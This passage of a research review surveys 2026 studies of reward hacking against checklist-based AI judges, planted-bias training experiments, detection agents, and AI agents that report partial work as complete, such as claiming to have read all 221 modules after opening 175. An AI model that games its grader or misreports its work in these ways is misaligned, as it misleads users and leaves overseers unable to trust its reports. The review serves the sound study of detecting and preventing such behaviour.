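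The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. As training continued, the policy triggered more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds. The shares are approximate because language models both described and sorted the errors.

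### What an accurate judge still rewards

Even if a judge applied every item correctly, a policy could still raise its score by adding whatever the checklist lists and neglecting everything else. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they graded with the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they graded without it.

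The judges without a checklist also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the items mostly reward what an answer includes. The researchers sorted 12,956 items by what a judge has to look for. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the absence of a fault, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried only 8.6%. Checklist writers can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but they can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

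During training, the share of presence items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Items that require safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. Items that require a specific factual statement, which make up half the total weight, gained only 12.5 percentage points. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

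Longer answers contain more claims and so more false ones. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence items tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The fall in factual correctness may therefore partly reflect length, because the rating scale counted errors, and an answer three times as long with the same error rate would score lower. A patient who reads the whole answer still meets more false statements, but the individual sentences are not necessarily less reliable.

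The instructions for judging without a checklist also put the trained model at a disadvantage. They made conciseness one of the rated qualities and ranked a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. A reader who wanted thorough coverage might judge differently, so the direction of change (more coverage, less focus and accuracy) is better supported than the 78.4% figure. On HealthBench questions, the same judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original set.

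A stronger judge also reduced this problem but did not solve it. In medicine, the overall rating by one panel model fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this explanation. For medical advice, training raised scores on the detailed criteria and lowered them on the physicians' criteria. The same judge gave both sets of scores, so the difference must lie in what the criteria cover. The trained model wrote four times as much as the original. But the harm depends on the field. In dialogue and creative writing, two judges without a checklist both preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed.

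Checklists can also contain errors. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists that eleven current models wrote for questions the available evidence could not settle. An unsupported conclusion scored at least as high as an honest answer in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training, because most other remedies act only during training and leave the faulty items in place.

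### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running a panel of three expensive models at every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how much the policy's ordinary answers differ from those it would give if it could read the checklist.

The procedure has three steps. First, the policy receives a question together with its checklist and writes ten answers. Next, the researchers compute how probable each of these answers is for the same policy, once with the checklist in its prompt and once with the question alone. Then they subtract:

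gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the question) − ℓ(answer, given the question and the checklist)]

Here ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). If ℓ is −1.0 without the checklist and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.4. If ℓ without the checklist later rises to −0.8, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means that, given only the question, the model would now write much as it does when also given the checklist.

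Answers that a model writes with access to the checklist make a good target. By the panel's standard, even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could read the checklist, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the checklist.

In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best score. With the weak judges, the gap then stopped narrowing or widened again. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no sign of when to stop training.

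However, the gap cannot reveal faults that the checklist leaves out, because it is measured against checklist-guided answers. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the judges without a checklist preferred the original model's answers. A developer can use the gap to detect that the policy is learning to exploit the judge, but not that the checklist rewards the wrong things.

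### Planted biases: how training finds a weakness

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell why a policy exploits one and not another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a controlled environment, CHERRL, to find out. They add a known bias to the reward:

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × b

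One judge applies the checklist to give the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a certain irrelevant feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers tested four features: particular words, friendly phrases such as good wishes, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed output structure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each feature in two settings, general instructions and medical conversations from HealthBench.

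Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the policy did not discover the friendly phrases in the general instructions or the fixed structure in the medical conversations. The researchers suspect that it came across these features too rarely. For the six runs with hacking, they dated the start of hacking to the step at which the biased score had clearly separated from the clean one and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

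| Setting | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| General instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Medical conversations | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
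| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurs in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it is rarer in good ones. Within each setting, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a habit that often accompanies good work spreads with it until the policy produces the habit often enough for the bonus to drive its further spread. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

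How fast a shortcut spread after its discovery depended on how hard it was to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the particular words every time, friendly phrases and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, and the fixed structure in only 66%. The fixed structure was also the only feature that spread slowly after its discovery, and a larger bonus did not speed it up.

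Reward hacking lowered performance on HealthBench. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias.

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because the step at which hacking begins is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only what a developer would normally have, which is the training step, prompt, answer, total score and checklist. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The fixed structure accounted for 82 of these, but it spread so gradually that its true onset is uncertain. General coding agents with the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from each step separately, missed three of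 the six cases, even when given the scores. A friendly ending looks normal in a single answer and is recognizable as a shortcut only when hundreds of answers start to end that way. Because all six runs contained hacking, these figures measure how accurately the agent dates an onset, not how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Judges that reason before they score

One obvious remedy is to have the judge reason before it gives a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller models to predict its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the reference judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. They then used each judge to train three policies.

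Training with judges that didn't reason led to reward hacking at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies got close to the top score from their own judge, while their score from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a checklist for each request, written by the reference judge, raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale up to 100, but the policies trained with it still ended up hacking the reward.

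An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned at length agreed with the reference almost equally well, at 89.3, but the policies trained with it also scored highly with the reference judge. Two judges with nearly the same accuracy on a fixed test led to opposite results in training. A fixed test measures accuracy on the kind of answers models usually write, but training leads the model to unusual answers that the judge scores wrongly. Judges that used about 43 tokens of reasoning allowed more hacking than those that used about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

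The apparent success was another form of hacking. The researchers read 100 answers by one of the high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The tactic still worked on the reference judge after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent it, and the tactic also worked on a different judge. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

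This result limits what we can conclude from comparing a training judge with a reference judge. The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge, so they probably shared its weaknesses, and their agreement with it was not independent evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues are better protected against this problem because the models on their panel come from three companies and none of them trained the judges. But an exploit that works on all four models would still look like real improvement in their data. Reading a sample of the answers is an easy additional check, and it was the one that worked for Liu and colleagues.

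### One run in sixteen

Giving the judge the correct answer does not rule out exploitation either. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident during the training of four models on each of four task mixtures. One of the 16 runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on factual questions. GPT-4o judged each answer against a reference answer, which amounts to a one-item checklist. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

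The trained model had not learned any new facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers as correct, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. (The post does not explain why the training curve was so much higher than the score on this sample.) Training had changed the format of the answers, which were now long, with headers, bold text, bullet points and sections of made-up background. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, the results differed by only a couple of percentage points, so repeated grading would not have exposed the problem.

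Su then had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers in this style without changing their content. Judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 percentage points for the models that had not learned the trick. The model that had learned it gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on the questions it had trained on. When a different model did the reformatting, the model that had learned the trick lost points on both sets, while the others gained up to 17. A model that reformats an answer might also correct it, so the gains may not come from format alone. The large gap between the judge's verdicts and the text match does not depend on this test.

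Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, which were full of examples and special rules, with a five-line prompt to judge whether the two answers mean the same. Su did many more runs, and the behaviour did not return. But it had appeared in only one of 16 runs before the change, and Su did not repeat that run with only the prompt changed. The case is better evidence that hacking can be sudden and hard to predict than that short instructions prevent it.

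### From single answers to multi-step work

Nearly all of these experiments score one written answer to one prompt. An agent reviewing 40 contracts also opens files, calls tools and decides when to stop, so the results apply more directly to some parts of its work than to others.

They apply most directly to the final report, which is itself a written answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has a judge score the agent's report against a checklist and gives this score the largest weight in the reward. Smaller parts of the reward cover format, citations and the use of search tools. Training on this combined reward likewise encourages the agent to write long reports and add whatever the items list, and the judge can make the same three kinds of error. Rewarding citations may limit unsupported claims, but a reward for searching can become one more presence item if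 the agent can earn it without using what it finds.

Some direct evidence from agents comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly revised an agent to raise a judge's score. The score rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change, because the revisions had only brought its wording closer to the judge's. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that even a judge that reads the whole trajectory may reward a fluent account of work that failed.

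The percentages do not carry over to agents' multi-step work. The 65% exploitation rate, for example, was measured with one weak judge, one set of checklists and one kind of question. A trajectory also contains evidence that a written answer lacks. If an item requires that a tool returned the text of contract 27, the judge can look for the tool's response in the record and has little to infer. Judges should therefore make fewer errors of the second and third kinds on such items. But they can also overlook more in a record of several hundred steps, and none of these studies measured which effect is larger. Agents trained with CM2 improved on tests that used none of their training checklists, so training agents on checklists does not always lead to the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

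The self-internalization gap would need changes before it could monitor an agent. Much of a trajectory is tool output, which the policy did not write, so the probability of that text is not evidence of how the policy tends to behave. The answers being compared would also diverge after the first tool call that differed.

In these experiments, the policies mostly raised their scores by adding text. The biggest difference for an agent is that it can also benefit from skipping work, as in the superficial contract review. Its incentive to take shortcuts should therefore be stronger than anything these studies measured, unless the judge checks the work directly.

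CHERRL's results suggest that a policy might find this shortcut early. Early in training, a sentence such as "I reviewed all 40 contracts" would come mostly from attempts in which the agent had really done so. The sentence would therefore be more common in good attempts than in bad ones, and training would reinforce it along with them, even though the agent can write it just as easily without reading the contracts. No one has yet tested this prediction with planted biases in an agent's training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) observed something similar in single answers. As training went on, a policy increasingly claimed that its response met the checklist even though it lacked the explanation or derivation the user had requested, and the judge could still give such responses high scores.

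## Partial work reported as complete

In the superficial contract review, the agent opens only nine of 40 contracts but reports on all of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often current agents do this when the whole task is feasible and nobody tells them to cheat. They count an *overclaim* when an agent's final response reports work that its own trajectory shows it did not do. This test doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on whether the result is correct. An agent can therefore overclaim without *false success*, which is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts.

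### The five reviews in OverclaimBench

The benchmark OverclaimBench has five scenarios. In each, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in every collection.

| Scenario | What the agent must decide | Files | Defects | Example of a planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them |
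| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud-detection alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check | Whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks authorisation for the first account only |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
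| Sprint planning | Which tasks a software team should do next | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while it is failing |

Before any agent ran, the researchers listed every line a reader would need to recognise each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it.

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every collection fit into each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the largest collection filled 76% of the smallest of these windows. The prompts also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

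A file counts as *touched* if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. Seeing the file's name is not enough. Files read by subagents, which are agents the main agent starts to do part of the work, also count. The rule is lenient. Contract 27 would count as touched even if the agent saw only its first page, although the dangerous clause is on page 31.

### What the agents read and what they reported

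A program identified the runs in which the agent touched every file. For the other 774 runs, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final message, its saved report and a list of the touched and untouched files, and chose one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | Some content from every file reached the agent | 366 | 32.1% |
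| Admission | The agent disclosed that its coverage was partial | 152 | 13.3% |
| Omission | The agent neither disclosed the gap nor claimed to have read everything | 213 | 18.7% |
| Explicit overclaim | The agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if it ends in an omission or an overclaim, and 80.4% of incomplete runs did. In 52.8% of incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. When the judge repeated its verdicts eight times, they all agreed on 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim, which do not affect the 80.4% because both count as misleading.

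A targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large collection, but the brief is at fault if its reader cannot tell that some files went unread. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules and added "not a sample". It had opened 175, and one of the other 46 contained the defect it missed. In a proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

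Omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the model had not opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. By contrast, Opus 5 wrote in one proof review that it had read only 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and that the main gap was a group of 113 unread proofs.

The ranking of the models depends on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, while Opus 5 did so in 59.0%. But Grok-4.6 did not mention the missing work in another 65.9%, an omission Opus 5 never made. When both kinds of misleading report are counted, Opus 5 had the lowest rate at 59.0%, compared with 75.6% for Grok-4.6, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest at 96.2%. A checklist that covers only false statements would miss most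 of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

Whether an agent claimed a complete review depended little on how much it had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

A judge that sees only the agent's report would pass an agent that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file and fail one that admitted skipping some. Training on the item "Did the agent review every file?" would therefore discourage agents from admitting that their work is incomplete.

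### Missed defects

Every run offered one to four chances to find a planted defect. The share that agents missed varied with the verdict.

| Verdict | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| All files touched | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

The miss rate for agents that overclaimed was 1.8 times that of agents that touched every file. Whether an agent reported a defect depended largely on what it had seen, not on what it claimed. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every line needed to recognise them, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap had an even higher miss rate, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. But their readers knew that something might be missing, while readers of an overclaim have no reason to look further.

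Agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects. One reason is the lenient rule, which let 17.8% of these runs qualify even though they covered less than half of the lines. Another is that an agent can read a defect without noticing it, which a record of opened files cannot show. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, some runs approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the model had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one it was given. Those runs also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

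### Dividing the work among subagents

If agents skip files because reading them is laborious, dividing the work among subagents should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 additional runs with three Claude models and three GPT models. The prompt required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
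|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (out of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents made the reviews more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, so a user would be better off overall. However, the remaining gaps came with a warning even less often than before. This may be because the main agent relies on its subagents' summaries and has no information about what they skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

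The percentages in OverclaimBench apply to demanding work, not to agent tasks in general. The researchers designed its only five scenarios to require thoroughness, with large collections and evidence spread over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs, since all twelve models misled the reader in more than half of their incomplete runs.

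### Reports on real coding work

Reports from everyday use contain similar problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases from conversations in which a software developer challenged a coding agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes.

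| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raises a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and promises that the user will see everything, but the interface still requests 100 |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when the folder contains ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording without a test that isolates it |
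| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent calls a new release healthy on the basis of a check on the previous version |

(A claim can belong to more than one category.)

Many of these reports described real work. In one case, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request had not changed. This run would pass a checklist with only the items "Did the agent merge the changes?" and "Do the tests pass?" To catch the error, the checklist would also need an item on whether the pull request was updated.

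These categories describe errors that developers noticed, so they may undercount subtle ones. To estimate how common such errors are, Yang and colleagues also annotated a random sample of 435 reports, one per session. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 37.2% of the reports, and two or more in 100 reports. This standard is broader than OverclaimBench's definition of an overclaim because it includes wrong explanations and unsupported conclusions as well as claims of work that was never done.

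Developers needed an average of 4.3 further messages to get a report corrected after a challenge. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trajectory before it and look for the four categories of error. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. With only a general request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. Both versions had access to the trajectory, so the difference came from specifying which errors to look for. However, the researchers who defined the categories also annotated the test reports, which may favour a detector built on those categories.

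### Progress reports during a task

Agents also report their progress before they finish, and many agent frameworks use these reports to decide whether the agent should continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. They required the agent to end every message to a customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They then compared the label with the actual state of the environment, so they needed no judge.

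GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave correct labels 91–99% of the time before acting and 87–89% of the time after completing the task, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong labels named an earlier stage than the agent had reached, and only 10–18% claimed completion too soon. GPT-6 Astra labelled every mid-task message correctly when the researchers ignored extra formatting around its labels, but recognised completion only 48% of the time.

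Inaccurate reports do not always overstate the agent's work, and some overclaims may come from the agent losing track of what it has done. OverclaimBench could not detect reports that understate the work, because it gives the same verdict to every run that touched all the files, even if the agent called its review partial. Losing track is a less convincing explanation for an agent that opened one proof out of 240.

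In a second test, with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was as unfinished as before, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over. A checklist item about whether the task is complete has the same ambiguity, and an item about a particular result would avoid it. Reminders, and even stating the correct stage in the prompt, did not generally make the labels reliable.

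### What training may have rewarded

One of two explanations Smyth and colleagues suggest for overclaims is that graders in training could not tell reported work from real work, and so rewarded convincing summaries. OpenAI gave the same explanation for false statements its model o3 made about its own actions. The company later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped partway through one it could have finished.

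The other suggestion could hold even if the grader was good. If the training tasks were short enough, models may have done all the work they reported. Training would then have given the same reward to a model that had learned to finish the work and to one that had learned to say it was finished. The difference would appear only later, on work long or tedious enough that the second model would skip some of it and still report it as finished.

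These explanations call for different remedies. A grader that checks the trajectory would address the first, but it would change nothing if reported and real work never differed in training. The second calls for longer training tasks in which reported and real work do differ. OverclaimBench tests finished models, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Ryan Greenblatt's observations fit the first explanation somewhat better. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he describes agents that skip parts of large tasks and then present the work as finished. They typically skipped the harder parts, where it is not obvious at a glance whether the work was completed. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out the parts where a failure would have been visible.

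In one of his examples, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

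Greenblatt calls the general pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, in which the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He attributes most of the behaviour to habits that scored well in training and to something like motivated reasoning, and does not think it follows a deliberate plan to deceive. An exit checklist, which the agent had to complete before stopping, helped somewhat, but the agent invented excuses such as a lack of time and sometimes falsely claimed to have completed the checklist.

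This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models and with unusually difficult, loosely specified projects. Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that the behaviour would become much rarer within a year on tasks as hard for future models as his were for these two. Five months later, OverclaimBench found it still common in newer models, although it tested file reviews, which are a different kind of task.

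### Sensitivity to what graders reward

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) explains that this differs from reward hacking because a model can hack a reward without reasoning about what would earn it. For example, an agent might claim full coverage out of habit. Reward-seeking can also occur without hacking, as when an agent reads all 40 contracts only because it expects the grader to check.

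In ordinary tests, a reward-seeker and a model that serves its developer look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure is

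gap = (promises broken if the grader wants completion) − (promises broken if the grader wants honesty)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. The disagreement between the two authorities matters because models tended to assume that all authorities shared a preference when the documents described it for only one. A change in behaviour then did not show which authority's preference the model was following.

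The researchers applied the test to two stages of a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model also broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it had read any of the documents. By default it acted as if completion was what counted, but it became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run in tests of coding style. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after training that taught it to hack rewards.

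These results make it plausible that an agent reports complete work because it expects graders to reward completion. They do not show that this caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench, which tested different, fully trained models. The effect may also depend on how a model is trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

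### How an unrewarded habit can spread

A theory of these changes has to explain how training can spread a trait that no reward targets. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, a simple version would be

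new share of a trait = old share × (average reward with the trait / average reward overall)

Suppose 40% of contract reviews contain the sentence "I read every contract", and these score 0.8 on average, while the rest score 0.5. The overall average is 0.62, so after one round the sentence's share rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.62, or about 52%, even if no checklist item mentions it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick that works only on contract reviews earns reward on few tasks, while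 working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This would be awkward for developers, who also vary training tasks to prevent models from learning narrow tricks.

### Differences between models

Højmark and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

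An agent can leave less work unfinished and still cheat more. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, which he attributes mostly to its larger context window. But he saw far more cheating from Opus 4.6. Part of that increase may come from the tasks, because he began giving his agents more work on which cheating is likely at about the time he switched models.

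## Final answers given before the work is finished

An agent can give its final answer before the task is finished without making any false statement about its work. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the programs that run the loop of model replies and tool calls. In 13 of them, the model ends the loop by producing a fixed phrase, calling a special "finish" tool, or replying without a tool call. Three frameworks end it by their own rules, and the documentation of the last one was unclear. In one test run, an agent had to bring a connection up to at least 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps and called the finish tool, which ended the run.

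Some early stops may be accidental. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that wrote down a hypothesis and then said it was ready for its next instruction. That message ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, before the agent had run any experiments. The agent may have meant only to pause, but nobody was there to reply.

### Why stopping early can score higher

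Suppose the agent has read 26 of the 40 contracts and written the entries for the other 14 from their file names. Its draft concludes that no contract carries unlimited liability. The judge sees only the draft and would score it 0.9.

Reading the other 14 contracts takes extra steps, which lower the agent's score by 0.05. The agent also estimates a 30% chance of finding a clause that contradicts the draft, as contract 27 does. It would then have to change its ratings, summary and recommendations. Suppose the hurried revision scores 0.8 because some passages no longer fit together.

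| Choice | Judge sees only the report | Judge compares the conclusion with the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Read the rest | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.82 | 0.82 |

With a judge that sees only the report, stopping would score higher even if steps carried no penalty, since reading on would then score 0.87. The second judge gives a wrong conclusion 0.4, so reading on is the better choice. In this example, that holds as long as a wrong conclusion scores less than about 0.63.

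### Illusory completion in search agents

Search agents face the same choice when an answer has to meet several conditions at once. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested them on 215 such questions from five benchmarks, each with at least three independent conditions. One question was which rabbi had worked for both a congregation in Philadelphia and one in West Hartford, Connecticut. An agent found a rabbi who had led the Connecticut congregation. When it searched for a link to Philadelphia, it found little more than a wedding he had conducted, but it named him anyway. The correct answer was a rabbi who served in Philadelphia from 1920 to 1925 and then moved to Connecticut.

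Ko and colleagues call it *illusory completion* when an agent treats a question as solved although the evidence contradicts at least one condition or does not yet establish it. To detect this, they had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, keep a ledger of each run. After every step, the model recorded whether the search results confirmed, refuted or left unknown each condition for each candidate answer. It also recorded whether the agent had affirmed the condition, denied it or not addressed it. A final answer counts as *underverified* unless the search results confirm every condition.

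The two entries together define four patterns, and several can occur in the same run.

| Pattern | Search results | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Leave the condition unknown | Affirms that the answer meets it |
| Overlooked refutation | Refute the condition | Does not reject the answer on that ground |
| Stagnation | Leave the condition unknown | Repeats searches, with no change in the ledger over the last three steps |
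| Premature exit | Leave the condition unknown | Never addresses it |

Three human annotators checked the ledger's verdicts on each of 30 runs. Their individual judgments matched the ledger 93% of the time, and the majority matched it in every run. All 30 runs had fewer than six tool calls, so the ledger's accuracy on long runs is less certain.

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
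|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 7.0% | 94.9% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
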